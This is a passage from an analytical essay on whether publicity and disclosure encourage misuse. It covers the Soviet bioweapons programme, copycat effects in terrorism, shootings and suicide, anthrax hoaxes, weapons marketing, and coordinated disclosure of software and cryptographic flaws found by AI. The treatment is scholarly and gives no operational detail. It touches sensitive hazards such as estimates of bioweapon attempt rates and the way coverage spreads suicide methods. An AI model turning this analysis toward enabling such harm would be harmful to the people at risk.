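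At the end of 1971 the Soviet Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The expanded programme used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier and harder to treat. It eventually employed about 65,000 people (Smithson 2025, *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*).

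Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, FAS's summary of the book. They thought it might have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The Bangor Daily News quotes a stronger passage, in which they wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

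Two years later Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. This doesn't necessarily contradict the book. Soviet leaders could have decided to cheat for other reasons and then produced more anthrax because they thought the Americans were doing the same.

Leitenberg based his conclusion on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior scientists from the programme. The CISSM slides record that no informant had heard of the deception. The Central Committee documents he obtained do not mention it either, but they date from 1986 to 1992, well over a decade after the decision. The programme was also so secret that even its senior scientists did not know how the leadership had reached its decisions. The lack of evidence is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that the deception mattered.

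Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, took the possibility of harm more seriously. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), he asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The FBI and the army had run a double-agent operation meant partly to lead Soviet chemists into a dead end. Ramsay, in *Cold War Stories*, relays a report that Garthoff later said the operation may instead have spurred the Soviets to make more lethal chemical and biological agents.

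Garthoff also found an archive reference to a secret Soviet decree of August 1967, which Zilinskas describes. The decree reviewed evidence of an extensive and successful American chemical and biological programme and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. But the United States did have such a programme in 1967, so the false information could only have exaggerated its size or success.

### Soviet motives and American publications

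Some people wanted a larger Soviet programme for their own reasons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind after the authorities had suppressed genetics for decades. Former weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that he was not personally interested in biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain power and money for research. Zilinskas repeats a possibly apocryphal remark by Ovchinnikov that the Communist Party would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one weapon.

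Ovchinnikov's main ally in the army was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought that nuclear weapons had made his programme pointless, so he needed an American threat to justify it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had merely moved their work to companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, so Smirnov could have made this argument without the FBI's deception. Smithson, who interviewed more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, also gives Ovchinnikov a central role and does not list the deception among the reasons for the programme.

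There is better evidence that the Soviet programme benefited from true information. Theodor Rosebury, who had led American wartime research on airborne infections, published an article and a book on biological warfare in the late 1940s. They made the weapons seem useful, and according to Zilinskas, some former Soviet scientists regarded them as the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. The Pentagon later released technical reports on its biological munitions, and Soviet engineers apparently copied one of the designs. FAS notes that when American officials reclassified many documents in 2001, they could not withdraw reports that had been circulating for more than 35 years.

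The deception was different because it was false and concerned a rival's intentions. An honest warning about anthrax may reveal what the weapon can do without suggesting that the country giving the warning is building one. The double agent's story that the Americans were already cheating gave Soviet officials a reason to cheat too, and made Nixon's true announcement harder to believe.

Soviet officials might have doubted him anyway. In August 1972 their health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. Britain's original draft of the convention had included on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them. Regular inspections could have given Soviet officials more reason to trust the announcement, and would have made their own programme much harder to hide.

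### Szilard's cobalt bomb

Szilard had asked for secrecy in the 1930s, but on 26 February 1950 he described a possible doomsday weapon on the radio, a nuclear bomb that would use cobalt to produce exceptionally dangerous fallout. He wanted listeners to understand that nuclear technology would soon be able to end human life on Earth, and did not want anyone to build the bomb.

Szilard seems to have been the first to suggest a cobalt bomb in public, so his talk could have given governments a new idea as well as a warning. According to the usual account, which often appears without supporting documents, the US Air Force later requested cobalt bombs or similar weapons and investigated them seriously, but never deployed any. Even if the account is accurate, Szilard may not have prompted the request, since the American government employed many physicists who could have thought of the same thing.

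The most discussed recent sign of interest in a cobalt bomb came in 2015, when Russian television showed a plan for a nuclear torpedo that would leave coastal areas uninhabitable for a long time. Some outside analysts suspected that the torpedo might use cobalt, but this remains speculation, and a link to Szilard would be even more speculative.

If the weapon Szilard described worked as he feared, it would kill the attacker's own people. A government could use it mainly as a threat, which would work only if it told its enemies about the weapon. Szilard's talk therefore encouraged military planners much less than Cohen's warnings about anthrax, which described it as both devastating and cheap. It is hard to tell whether the talk also made people more cautious about nuclear weapons in general, as Szilard had hoped.

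### What a government needs to start

The Japanese and Soviet programmes had determined advocates inside the state. Ishii lobbied his superiors, Maslov and Flerov wrote to their leaders, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov wanted money for work they already favoured. A treaty, a gap in the journals or a report about a rival could help them win the argument. Without one of these, they could probably have found another justification, because the scientists and the money were already there.

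Secrecy, like publicity, can therefore give a state a reason to start a programme. It also makes a false reason hard to challenge. Zilinskas points out that Soviet decision-makers who heard that an American programme was continuing had little information with which to dispute the claim. Secrecy also kept the American officials responsible for Nixon's policy from knowing about the double agent's story, which is partly why it continued for more than a year.

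## Whether coverage of attacks and advertising of weapons lead to copying

Terrorist attacks, shootings and suicides happen often enough for researchers to test whether more of them follow heavier news coverage. They can't run such a test on a single event, such as Stalin's decision to build a bomb after Flerov's letter. Most of the research on news coverage concerns the copycat effect, a rise in similar acts after one is publicised, and nearly all of it involves means that many people already have or can easily get.

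### Press attention and terrorist attacks

Jetter (2017), in *The effect of media attention on terrorism*, studied 61,132 attack days, each a day on which a particular country suffered at least one terrorist attack. The data covered 201 countries from 1970 to 2012 and left out attacks in the United States. To measure attention, he counted the New York Times articles that mentioned the country that day and subtracted the country's usual number. He then counted the attacks in the same country over the following week.

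A simple comparison of coverage and later attacks could mislead in either direction. If a terrorist leader releases a video announcing a new campaign, coverage and attacks may both rise without the coverage causing the attacks. If the video also leads the police to tighten security, attacks may fall, making coverage look harmless. Jetter found no significant link in an ordinary regression that allowed for lasting differences between countries.

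He therefore looked for something that changed the coverage but had no other influence on terrorists, which statisticians call an instrumental variable. He chose natural disasters in the United States that lasted a single day. A storm in Tennessee takes up space in an American newspaper, but it is hard to see how else it could affect a bomber in Iraq. After adjusting for the features of each attack, the country and the date, he found that a disaster reduced coverage by about 0.36 articles and the next week's attacks by almost half an attack. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of an article:

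0.50 fewer attacks ÷ 0.36 fewer articles ≈ 1.4 attacks per article

That is equivalent to about three deaths. Attacks were as common on disaster days as on others, so terrorists did not seem to be anticipating the disasters. They also did not seem to be postponing attacks until a quieter news day, because the number of attacks did not rebound within 60 days.

The figure of 1.4 is hard to take literally, though the direction of the effect is more believable. A disaster also pushes terrorism off television and out of other newspapers, so the estimate for a single New York Times article includes the effect of all the other coverage that disappeared. The measure of coverage is crude too, since an article that mentions Iraq may be about an election. The result also depends on the 2.5% of attack days that coincided with a disaster.

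Jetter's study is also more about persistence than imitation. Groups that were already fighting and already had weapons presumably carried out many of the later attacks. Jetter suggests that such groups use media attention while they have it to spread fear and find recruits. In *Terrorism and the Media* (2017), he similarly found that American television coverage of al-Qaeda led to more attacks by the group. Neither result shows that news reports turn peaceful people into terrorists or lead terrorists to take up a new kind of weapon.

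### Mass shootings

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, looked for imitation in the timing of American attacks. They used 232 mass killings from 2006 to 2013, each with at least four victims, and 188 school shootings from 1998 to 2013. Their model adds a contribution from earlier attacks to a background rate:

expected attacks today = background rate + n × (combined influence of earlier attacks, fading with time)

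Here n is the average number of new attacks that one attack directly inspires. For mass killings with guns, the best estimate of n was 0.30, with a 95% range from 0.12 to 0.56, and the influence lasted 13 days on average. On the day after a killing, the model adds about 0.02 to the expected number of killings, compared with an overall average of 0.08 a day. Inspired killings can inspire others, but each generation is smaller than the last on average because n is below one. In total, a single killing leads to about 0.43 more on average. For school shootings, the estimate of n was 0.22.

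Towers and colleagues found no significant contagion among shootings with three or fewer deaths, and suggested that these are too common to be sensational. Their results offer little support for this explanation, because the estimate for the smaller shootings was 0.28, almost the same as for the mass killings. The range was much wider, from zero to 0.62, so the effect could be absent or as large as in the deadlier cases.

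Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their model tests only whether attacks cluster in time. It includes no measure of news coverage. James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, told The Trace (2023) that outside forces such as economic conditions could cause clusters, and that school shootings happen only when schools are open. The point about schools is a weaker objection here because the model adjusts for the season and the day of the week. The model also lets the background rate drift over time, but a short-lived outside cause could still look like contagion.

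Fox and four co-authors measured news coverage directly in a 2021 article. They found that mass public shootings strongly increased coverage, but that coverage had little short-term effect on later shootings. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a 2026 paper on violence and the media, also cites work by Lankford and Tomek, who found no clustering beyond chance when they used a different definition and model from Towers and colleagues.

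Jetter and Jay Walker reached the opposite conclusion in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US* (2022). They compared shootings with coverage on a national evening news programme from 2013 to mid-2016, using deaths in disasters worldwide as the outside influence on coverage. They found that more coverage led to more mass shootings over the next four to ten days. The studies differ in their years, definitions and statistical methods, and it is not clear which of these differences explains the disagreement. An effect that depends on such choices is probably modest or limited to certain kinds of shooting.

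The evidence that particular attackers imitate particular predecessors is firmer. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a 2026 case study, describes later attackers who praised the man responsible for the 2018 massacre in Pittsburgh. One attacked a Californian synagogue in April 2019 and named him five times in a manifesto. Another, who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in May 2022, had written the Pittsburgh attacker's name on his gun. Bostrom would call this a template hazard.

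One of these attacks came six months after the attack it honoured, and the other came three and a half years after. A model that tests for a rise in violence within two weeks would miss both, so the absence of short-term clustering is weak evidence against slower imitation. But the attackers' writings don't show whether they would have killed anyway. They may already have been set on violence and picked a hero from those the news had made famous.

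### Suicide reporting

Researchers have studied media coverage of suicide for much longer, and their findings are more consistent. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 studies and based its main results on the 20 with the lower risk of bias. After news of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%). Most of the studies followed the population for about a month. When the reports described the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%.

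General reporting on suicide had no detectable effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% change in suicides, and the uncertainty range included zero. This result isn't quite comparable with the celebrity one, because the general studies measured the effect of one more article, usually over a day or so, and combined very different kinds of story. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues note that stories about people who overcame a suicidal crisis might prevent deaths and so offset the harm from other articles.

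They suggest that reports could do harm by leading readers to identify with the dead person, making suicide seem a more normal response to trouble, or bringing a method to mind. The first would fit the finding that suicides rose more after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than after those of other celebrities (8%). Publicity for a weapon could work in similar ways.

Results varied widely between the studies in the review, and some that found no effect may have gone unpublished, which would make the 13% figure too high. The method also could not establish cause. Even so, the increase appears in several countries and over several decades, which is better evidence than exists for mass shootings.

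A new suicide method is a closer parallel to a new weapon, because most of the public has not heard of it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2013) studied five years of newspaper coverage of one new method in an Asian country. Each news item about it was associated with a 16% rise in deaths by that method the next day, but items about established methods showed no such association. In an earlier interview study, 87% of people who had survived an attempt with the new method said that news reports had contributed to their choice.

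Causation also ran the other way, since each death by the new method raised the next day's coverage of it by 31%. Chen and colleagues note that reporting peaked four months before deaths did, which suggests that coverage contributed to the deaths. Deaths stayed high after coverage fell because enough people knew of the method by then for its use to continue without publicity. Newspapers would therefore have had to limit their reporting early for restraint to be effective.

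Novelty may matter less than this study suggests. Cheng, Chen and Yip (2017) studied the same method in a nearby city and found that about 0.56 further deaths followed each article about it, compared with 0.50 for articles about other methods. However, their model also found that deaths did not lead to more news, which is odd because the newspapers were reporting real deaths. About a fifth of the deaths had no exact date, so the researchers assigned one at random within the likely period, and the model may therefore have placed some events in the wrong order.

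Suicide research has led to reporting guidelines that are a compromise between silence and full publicity. The World Health Organization and many national bodies ask journalists to leave out the method, avoid glorifying the death and say where readers can find help. The evidence supports careful reporting more clearly than it supports avoiding the subject.

### Hoaxes after the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in the autumn of 2001 received heavy news coverage. Using a Monterey Institute database of terrorism involving unconventional weapons, Dolnik and Pate (2002) counted 25 hoaxes in 2000 and at least 603 in 2001. Genuine incidents, which included plots and attempts to obtain materials as well as attacks, fell from 48 to 25.

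The surge was real, but it involved fewer people than incidents. Dolnik and Pate attribute 550 of the incidents in 2001, all hoaxes, to people expressing views about abortion. One anti-abortion activist mailed hundreds of fake anthrax letters to clinics. In December 2001 the FBI (2001) said prosecutors had charged about 40 people over anthrax hoaxes and threats. The database also relied on news reports. Reporters following the anthrax story closely may have noticed hoaxes they would have ignored a year earlier, although Dolnik and Pate think many still escaped notice.

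Anthrax hoaxes began before there had been a successful anthrax attack to copy. According to *Anthrax! Scary, Costly, Real* (1999), an article in a security magazine, the FBI examined more than 20 threats in the last quarter of 1998, and every incident reported up to then had been a hoax. These threats came about a year after Cohen held up his bag of sugar. Hoaxers could have learned from the warnings that the word "anthrax" would empty a building, but they could also have learned this from news coverage of early hoaxes.

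The problem lasted for years. Seven years after the letters, ABC News' *White Powder Scares Cost Law Enforcement Time, Money* reported that postal inspectors had responded to 2,893 incidents in a single year, many of them involving white powder. Some were false alarms from people who had found a harmless powder, so publicity had made the public nervous as well as giving hoaxers an idea. The Los Angeles Times (2009) described a man who allegedly sent 120 packets marked as anthrax samples to newspapers, a member of Congress and a McDonald's. Prosecutors said he had hoped to raise concern about anthrax and draw attention to his novel.

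The anthrax hoaxes are the best available test of how people respond to publicity for a biological weapon. Many people copied the attacks with fake letters, which required only an envelope and some powder, but hardly anyone used real anthrax.

### Guns in films, games and advertisements

News reports usually condemn an attack, while films and advertisements can make a weapon attractive. Kelly Dillon and Brad Bushman tested the effect of films in a 2017 experiment with 104 children aged 8 to 12. Pairs of children watched a 20-minute film clip that either showed guns or had them edited out. They then played in a room where a real but disabled handgun lay in a drawer. Children who had seen the clip with guns held the real handgun for a median of 53 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the others.

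Justin Chang and Bushman repeated the experiment in 2019 with a video game. Among the 220 children who found a gun, 62% of those who had played a version with guns touched it, compared with 44% of those who had played a non-violent version. Because the children were assigned at random, the groups should have been alike in other ways, which is a considerable advantage over the studies of news coverage. But the experiments measured curiosity and carelessness over a few minutes in a laboratory. The children had no wish to hurt anyone, and none had watched an advertisement.

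In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle. The families of nine victims sued Remington, which owned the brand, over marketing that they said appealed to troubled young men and promoted the rifle for combat. One advertisement told buyers to consider their "man card" reissued. A 2005 federal law protects gun companies from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but in 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court let the families proceed under a state law against unfair trade practices.

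In February 2022 Remington's insurers agreed to pay the families $73 million. The settlement, which gun-control campaigners regarded as a breakthrough, contains no finding that the advertisements influenced the gunman. His mother had bought the rifle legally, and no jury considered whether he had seen the marketing. Insurers may settle because a trial would be expensive or unpredictable, so the payment is better evidence of their legal risk than of the advertisements' effect on the gunman.

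In 2022 California barred the gun industry from advertising firearms in a way that appeared attractive to minors, and the publisher of a youth shooting magazine challenged the law. In September 2023 a federal appeals court held in *Junior Sports Magazines v. Bonta* that the law probably violated freedom of speech. Minors in California may use guns under supervision for hunting and target practice. The judges looked for evidence that truthful advertising about these lawful uses led minors to use guns unlawfully, but found none.

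The state had to justify its restriction on speech and failed to, so the ruling does not establish that such advertising is harmless. A researcher with the same record would conclude that nobody had done the study needed to find out. Such a study would be difficult because companies advertise where they expect customers, so places with more interest in guns are likely to have both more advertising and more guns.

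In June 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit by Mexico against American gun manufacturers. Mexico argued, among other things, that the companies designed and promoted some guns to appeal to drug cartels. The court said that these guns also appeal to many law-abiding buyers, and that selling them did not amount to helping the cartels commit crimes. It ruled only on legal responsibility and did not decide how much marketing affects demand among criminals.

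### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, released a short film called "Slaughterbots" with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In the opening scene, an executive shows an applauding audience a palm-sized drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. At the end, Russell calls for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaigners showed the film to diplomats at the United Nations in Geneva.

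Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticised the film a month later in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He agreed that someone could build a small drone of this kind, but disagreed that attackers could use it as a weapon of mass destruction. He knew of no government that planned to mass-produce such drones to kill civilians, and he thought terrorists would struggle to get thousands of them. He expected countermeasures, from jamming to simple physical barriers. He also doubted that a treaty would help, because terrorists could still make a crude version from commercial parts.

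Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018. In their view, Scharre had conceded the main point, that the technology was within reach. They accepted that a ban would not stop a hobbyist from building a few drones, but they wanted to prevent arms companies from mass-producing them, which could put vast numbers on the market and then in the hands of terrorists. They were also unwilling to rely on defences that did not yet exist.

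The two sides disagreed mainly about where a large supply would come from and who could cut it off. They said much less about whether the film might inspire an attack. It could have created an attention hazard by showing a frightening use for components already on sale. Scharre complained that the film exaggerated. Leitenberg made a similar complaint about anthrax, but he also argued that exaggeration attracts would-be attackers.

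The war in Ukraine has since settled part of the argument by showing that governments will produce cheap flying explosives on an enormous scale. Ukraine alone made more than a million small drones in 2024. Most of these drones have a human pilot, and the armies use them mainly against soldiers and vehicles. But in May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had committed crimes against humanity by using drones to hunt civilians around the city of Kherson.

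It would be hard to blame a film for any of this. Both armies needed weapons cheaper than missiles and artillery shells, and soldiers learned from what worked at the front. The film also did not bring about the treaty its makers wanted, although it became one of the best-known pieces of campaigning on the subject.

### How companies promote autonomous weapons

Arms companies now advertise drones in ways that make the film's opening scene look less like satire. In December 2024 the German company Helsing launched the HX-2, an attack drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres. It promoted the drone's resistance to jamming, low cost and suitability for mass production, and said that a human would remain in charge of critical decisions. Anduril, an American competitor, releases polished videos of its drones and missiles and has made its founder, Palmer Luckey, a minor celebrity. Such companies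 want to attract recruits and investors as well as generals.

Companies also change their claims about autonomy when it becomes embarrassing. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that the panel said could attack without a data link to its operator. Its maker, STM, had advertised the drone's autonomous features. After the report drew worldwide attention, STM's chief executive said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. This suggests that the company still wanted to avoid the stigma attached to autonomous weapons.

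Footage from real wars may persuade weapons buyers more than any launch event. Azerbaijan published videos of its drones, including the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, destroying Armenian vehicles in 2020, and many governments bought the TB2 over the next few years. It is hard to attribute these sales to the videos themselves, because military buyers would have studied the war anyway and had good reason to want an affordable weapon that seemed to work.

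Nobody appears to have measured whether this kind of promotion makes misuse seem more normal. The closest research concerns public attitudes to autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, found in a 2016 survey experiment that Americans became more willing to develop such weapons when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. This gives some support to the norm hazard that Bostrom described. A campaigner who warns that rivals are racing to build autonomous weapons could therefore increase support for building them.

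Frightening stories may have the opposite effect. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter reported in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about killer robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The connection may not be causal, since people who dislike such weapons may prefer different films. Both studies measured public opinion on military policy, which may be a poor guide to a terrorist's willingness to use a drone or an officer's willingness to send one after civilians.

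### Weapons that require rare skill

Most of these findings concern people who could act within days. An American who wants to imitate a shooting can often find a gun at home, and a hoaxer only has to mail a letter. Because the means are close at hand, publicity that changes what people notice or choose quickly changes what they do. For a biological weapon, the same change in motive may lead only to failed attempts.

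The record before 2001 fits this. Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a survey he revised until 2001, found abundant evidence of people who wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the ability. Publicity could supply some of that ability. *When severe violence becomes a script* describes research by Ray Surette, who found that imitation is more common in crimes such as theft, where the media can provide a usable technique, than in violence driven by emotion. By that reasoning, a report that explains how to overcome a technical obstacle would be more dangerous for a difficult weapon than for an easy one, because the obstacle was what had been stopping people.

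The percentages from suicide research don't transfer to such weapons, but they can illustrate the size of a similar effect. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 in a million capable doctoral-level biologists would try to cause an epidemic in a given year. If there were 100,000 such biologists and publicity raised that rate by 30%, there would be 0.009 additional attempts a year, or about one every 110 years. No statistical study could detect such a small increase, but it might matter a great deal if one attempt could kill millions. If the necessary skill became more common, the number of additional attempts would grow in proportion.

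A successful attack would probably encourage more copying than coverage alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Motivations for Chemical and Biological Weapons Use* (2003) observed that terrorist groups tend to copy methods with a proven record, which is partly why they have mostly avoided chemical and biological weapons. It also warned that hyping the threat could give them a further incentive to use these weapons. The anthrax letters killed five people and produced hundreds of hoaxes. A chemical or biological attack that killed thousands would give capable groups the proof they have lacked that such weapons work, and the perpetrators would not need anyone else to publicise it.

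## Whether disclosing a weakness helps attackers or defenders first

A report about a flaw in banking software can help prevent theft if the bank fixes the flaw before thieves exploit it, whereas a news report about a shooting rarely helps anyone prevent the next one.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined when publishing research does more to promote misuse than to prevent it. They wrote after a dispute over whether OpenAI should have delayed the release of GPT-2, a text-writing model. People on both sides had borrowed their arguments from computer security, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments hold in every field.

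### What each side gains from a publication

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves, heard it from other attackers or read it in someone else's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore that last possibility and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise everyone could justify publishing on the grounds that someone else was about to.

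Attackers also have to be able to use what they read, and a bare idea is harder to use than working code, a distinction Hagendorff's scale also makes. Defensive research can help attackers too, since the design of a detector may show them how to avoid it.

Among attackers, publication most helps those who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Less capable attackers can't use the finding, and more capable ones don't need to be told about it. The zone is wide when only a few of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, because nearly every competent attacker learns something from it. Publishing ready-made attack code extends the zone to people with hardly any expertise. Withholding the code while publishing the idea therefore mainly hinders unskilled attackers, because skilled ones can write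 their own.

Defenders also gain only if they did not already know about the danger and can use the information. A warning is redundant if there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, but valuable if there are many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which matter. For the warning to help, someone then has to look for a fix, an effective fix has to be possible, and it has to reach the people at risk.

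These standards favour disclosing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to millions of computers. Attackers are also quite likely to find such flaws on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper showing that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The researcher knew of no simple and complete remedy except to replace the lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. He came from computer security, where people expect a published flaw to get fixed, but fixing this one would have required a visit to every building.

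Some weapons have hardly any defence that could be published. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing how to enrich uranium in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities, and centrifuge blueprints do not help anyone build better shelters. Some viruses still have no vaccine. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

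Their framework identifies which facts to look for but not how to combine them. It also focuses on whether attackers can obtain the means and succeed, and barely covers how many people a warning might tempt to try. Including that number and the time a defence takes makes the trade-off easier to see.

### How long a fix can take

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without a warning, attacks cause one unit of expected harm a year, or 10 units over ten years. A public warning immediately raises the number of attempts by 50%. Defenders need L years to develop and install protection, which then cuts each attempt's chance of success by 60%. Until the protection is in place, the harm is 1.5 units a year. Afterwards it is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 units a year. The total over ten years is:

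expected harm = 1.5L + 0.6(10 − L) = 6 + 0.9L

The warning was worthwhile if the protection takes less than about 4.4 years, and did more harm than good if it takes longer. The total is 8.7 if the protection takes three years and 10.5 if it takes five.

Telling defenders before the public reduces the total harm. If attackers don't learn of the weakness until the protection is ready, after L years, the harm stays at 1 unit a year until then and falls to 0.6 units a year afterwards. The total over ten years is then L + 0.6(10 − L) = 6 + 0.4L.

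| Years until protection is ready | Harm if everyone hears at once | Harm if only defenders hear until then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 13.2 | 9.2 |

The argument for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix a weakness, assumes that nobody leaks the secret and that the defenders work just as fast without public pressure. If the protection would take three years to finish after a public warning but seven years in private, the public warning does slightly less harm (8.7 units against 8.8).

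The result also depends on what defenders would have done without the warning. If they would have had the same protection after six years anyway, the total without a warning falls from 10 to 7.6, and the warning is worthwhile only if it brings protection in less than about 1.8 years. If the warning triples the number of attempts, no defence in this example is fast enough, because even the protected years are worse than years without a warning.

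### Software flaws before and after disclosure

Software provides the best evidence on how attackers respond to disclosure, because security companies can count attacks. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws before they were made public. They found 18 flaws that had been attacked before disclosure, and for 11 of them nobody had known about these early attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Afterwards the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

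Supporters and opponents of disclosure can both cite these results. A few skilled attackers had been exploiting the flaws for most of a year, and would probably have continued if nobody had told the defenders. But disclosure also led to attacks by many more people who could use the flaws but had not found them, which is consistent with the Goldilocks zone. The increase in attacks overstates the increase in harm, since many of the later attacks must have reached computers that were already patched. The study looked only at flaws that attackers had found, so it can't show how many others would have stayed unknown to attackers if nobody had published them.

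AI has since made flaws much easier to find. By mid-November 2026, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. That share now amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws, at least twice as many as the same share of the 2025 total. Attackers may also exploit more of the newer flaws later.

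Fixing the flaws is harder than finding them, except for companies with large staffs and automatic updates. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to the news site Krebs on Security. Fixes have come more slowly in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws with AI before criminals could use them. The project has about 200 member organisations and uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. In November, VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% had a fix.

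The project's supporters could reply that the ledger is only a snapshot, that a private report does not give attackers the flaw and that maintainers need time. But an attacker with a similar AI model can look for the same flaws without waiting for anyone to publish them. As more attackers gain such models, secrecy offers less protection and slow fixes become riskier. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They called the remaining time the "defenders' window", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some signatories build the models that both sides will use, so they have an interest in how urgent the problem seems, but VulnCheck's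 figures suggest that the backlog is real.

Coordinated disclosure still works when maintainers act quickly. In October 2026 an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software. Its developers checked the finding and released patches before anyone made the bug public, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*.

Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, thinks AI will eventually find all the old flaws and leave software safer, but he told Nolan (2026), in *‘This isn’t over’*, that he expected "two years of pretty scary disclosures" first. His view resembles the timing example with a short delay. He is probably right about software that updates itself, but less so about equipment that nobody maintains.

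### Publishing the lattice results in full

Encryption has usually favoured the defender more than other kinds of computer security have. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, explains that making a key one bit longer gives the defender slightly more work but doubles the attacker's. A mathematical discovery can remove this advantage by making the attacker's work grow much more slowly as keys get longer. Lengthening the keys may then not be enough, and defenders may have to replace the encryption method.

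Defenders had already begun such a replacement for another reason. Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve, if someone built one. Governments and companies are therefore moving to "post-quantum" methods that should resist such a machine.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum method for signing digital messages. The attack reduced the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and the developers withdrew it from the American standards process the next day, as ITWeb reported. No production system depended on HAWK, so the disclosure gave attackers nothing to exploit. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become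 good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new ones.

On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, with proofs, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind many post-quantum methods. An unreleased version of Claude had found a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two methods that the United States has already adopted as standards. A newly formed panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). These methods use several blocks of numbers, each of size n. If the number of blocks stays the same, the time needed for the attack grows roughly as follows:

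time ≈ n^(c × log n), where c is a constant

This growth is much slower than cryptographers had expected, so larger blocks would add less security than they thought. The two standards, however, keep n at 256 and become stronger by adding more blocks. At the sizes in use, the new attack takes far more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

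Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria clearly favoured publishing this result, because no attacker could use it and it helped defenders choose better methods. The other three papers raised confidence in a less efficient family of lattices, which gave designers an alternative if the standards weakened further. Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that it was publishing the papers so that others could test the work, find its limits and develop stronger standards.

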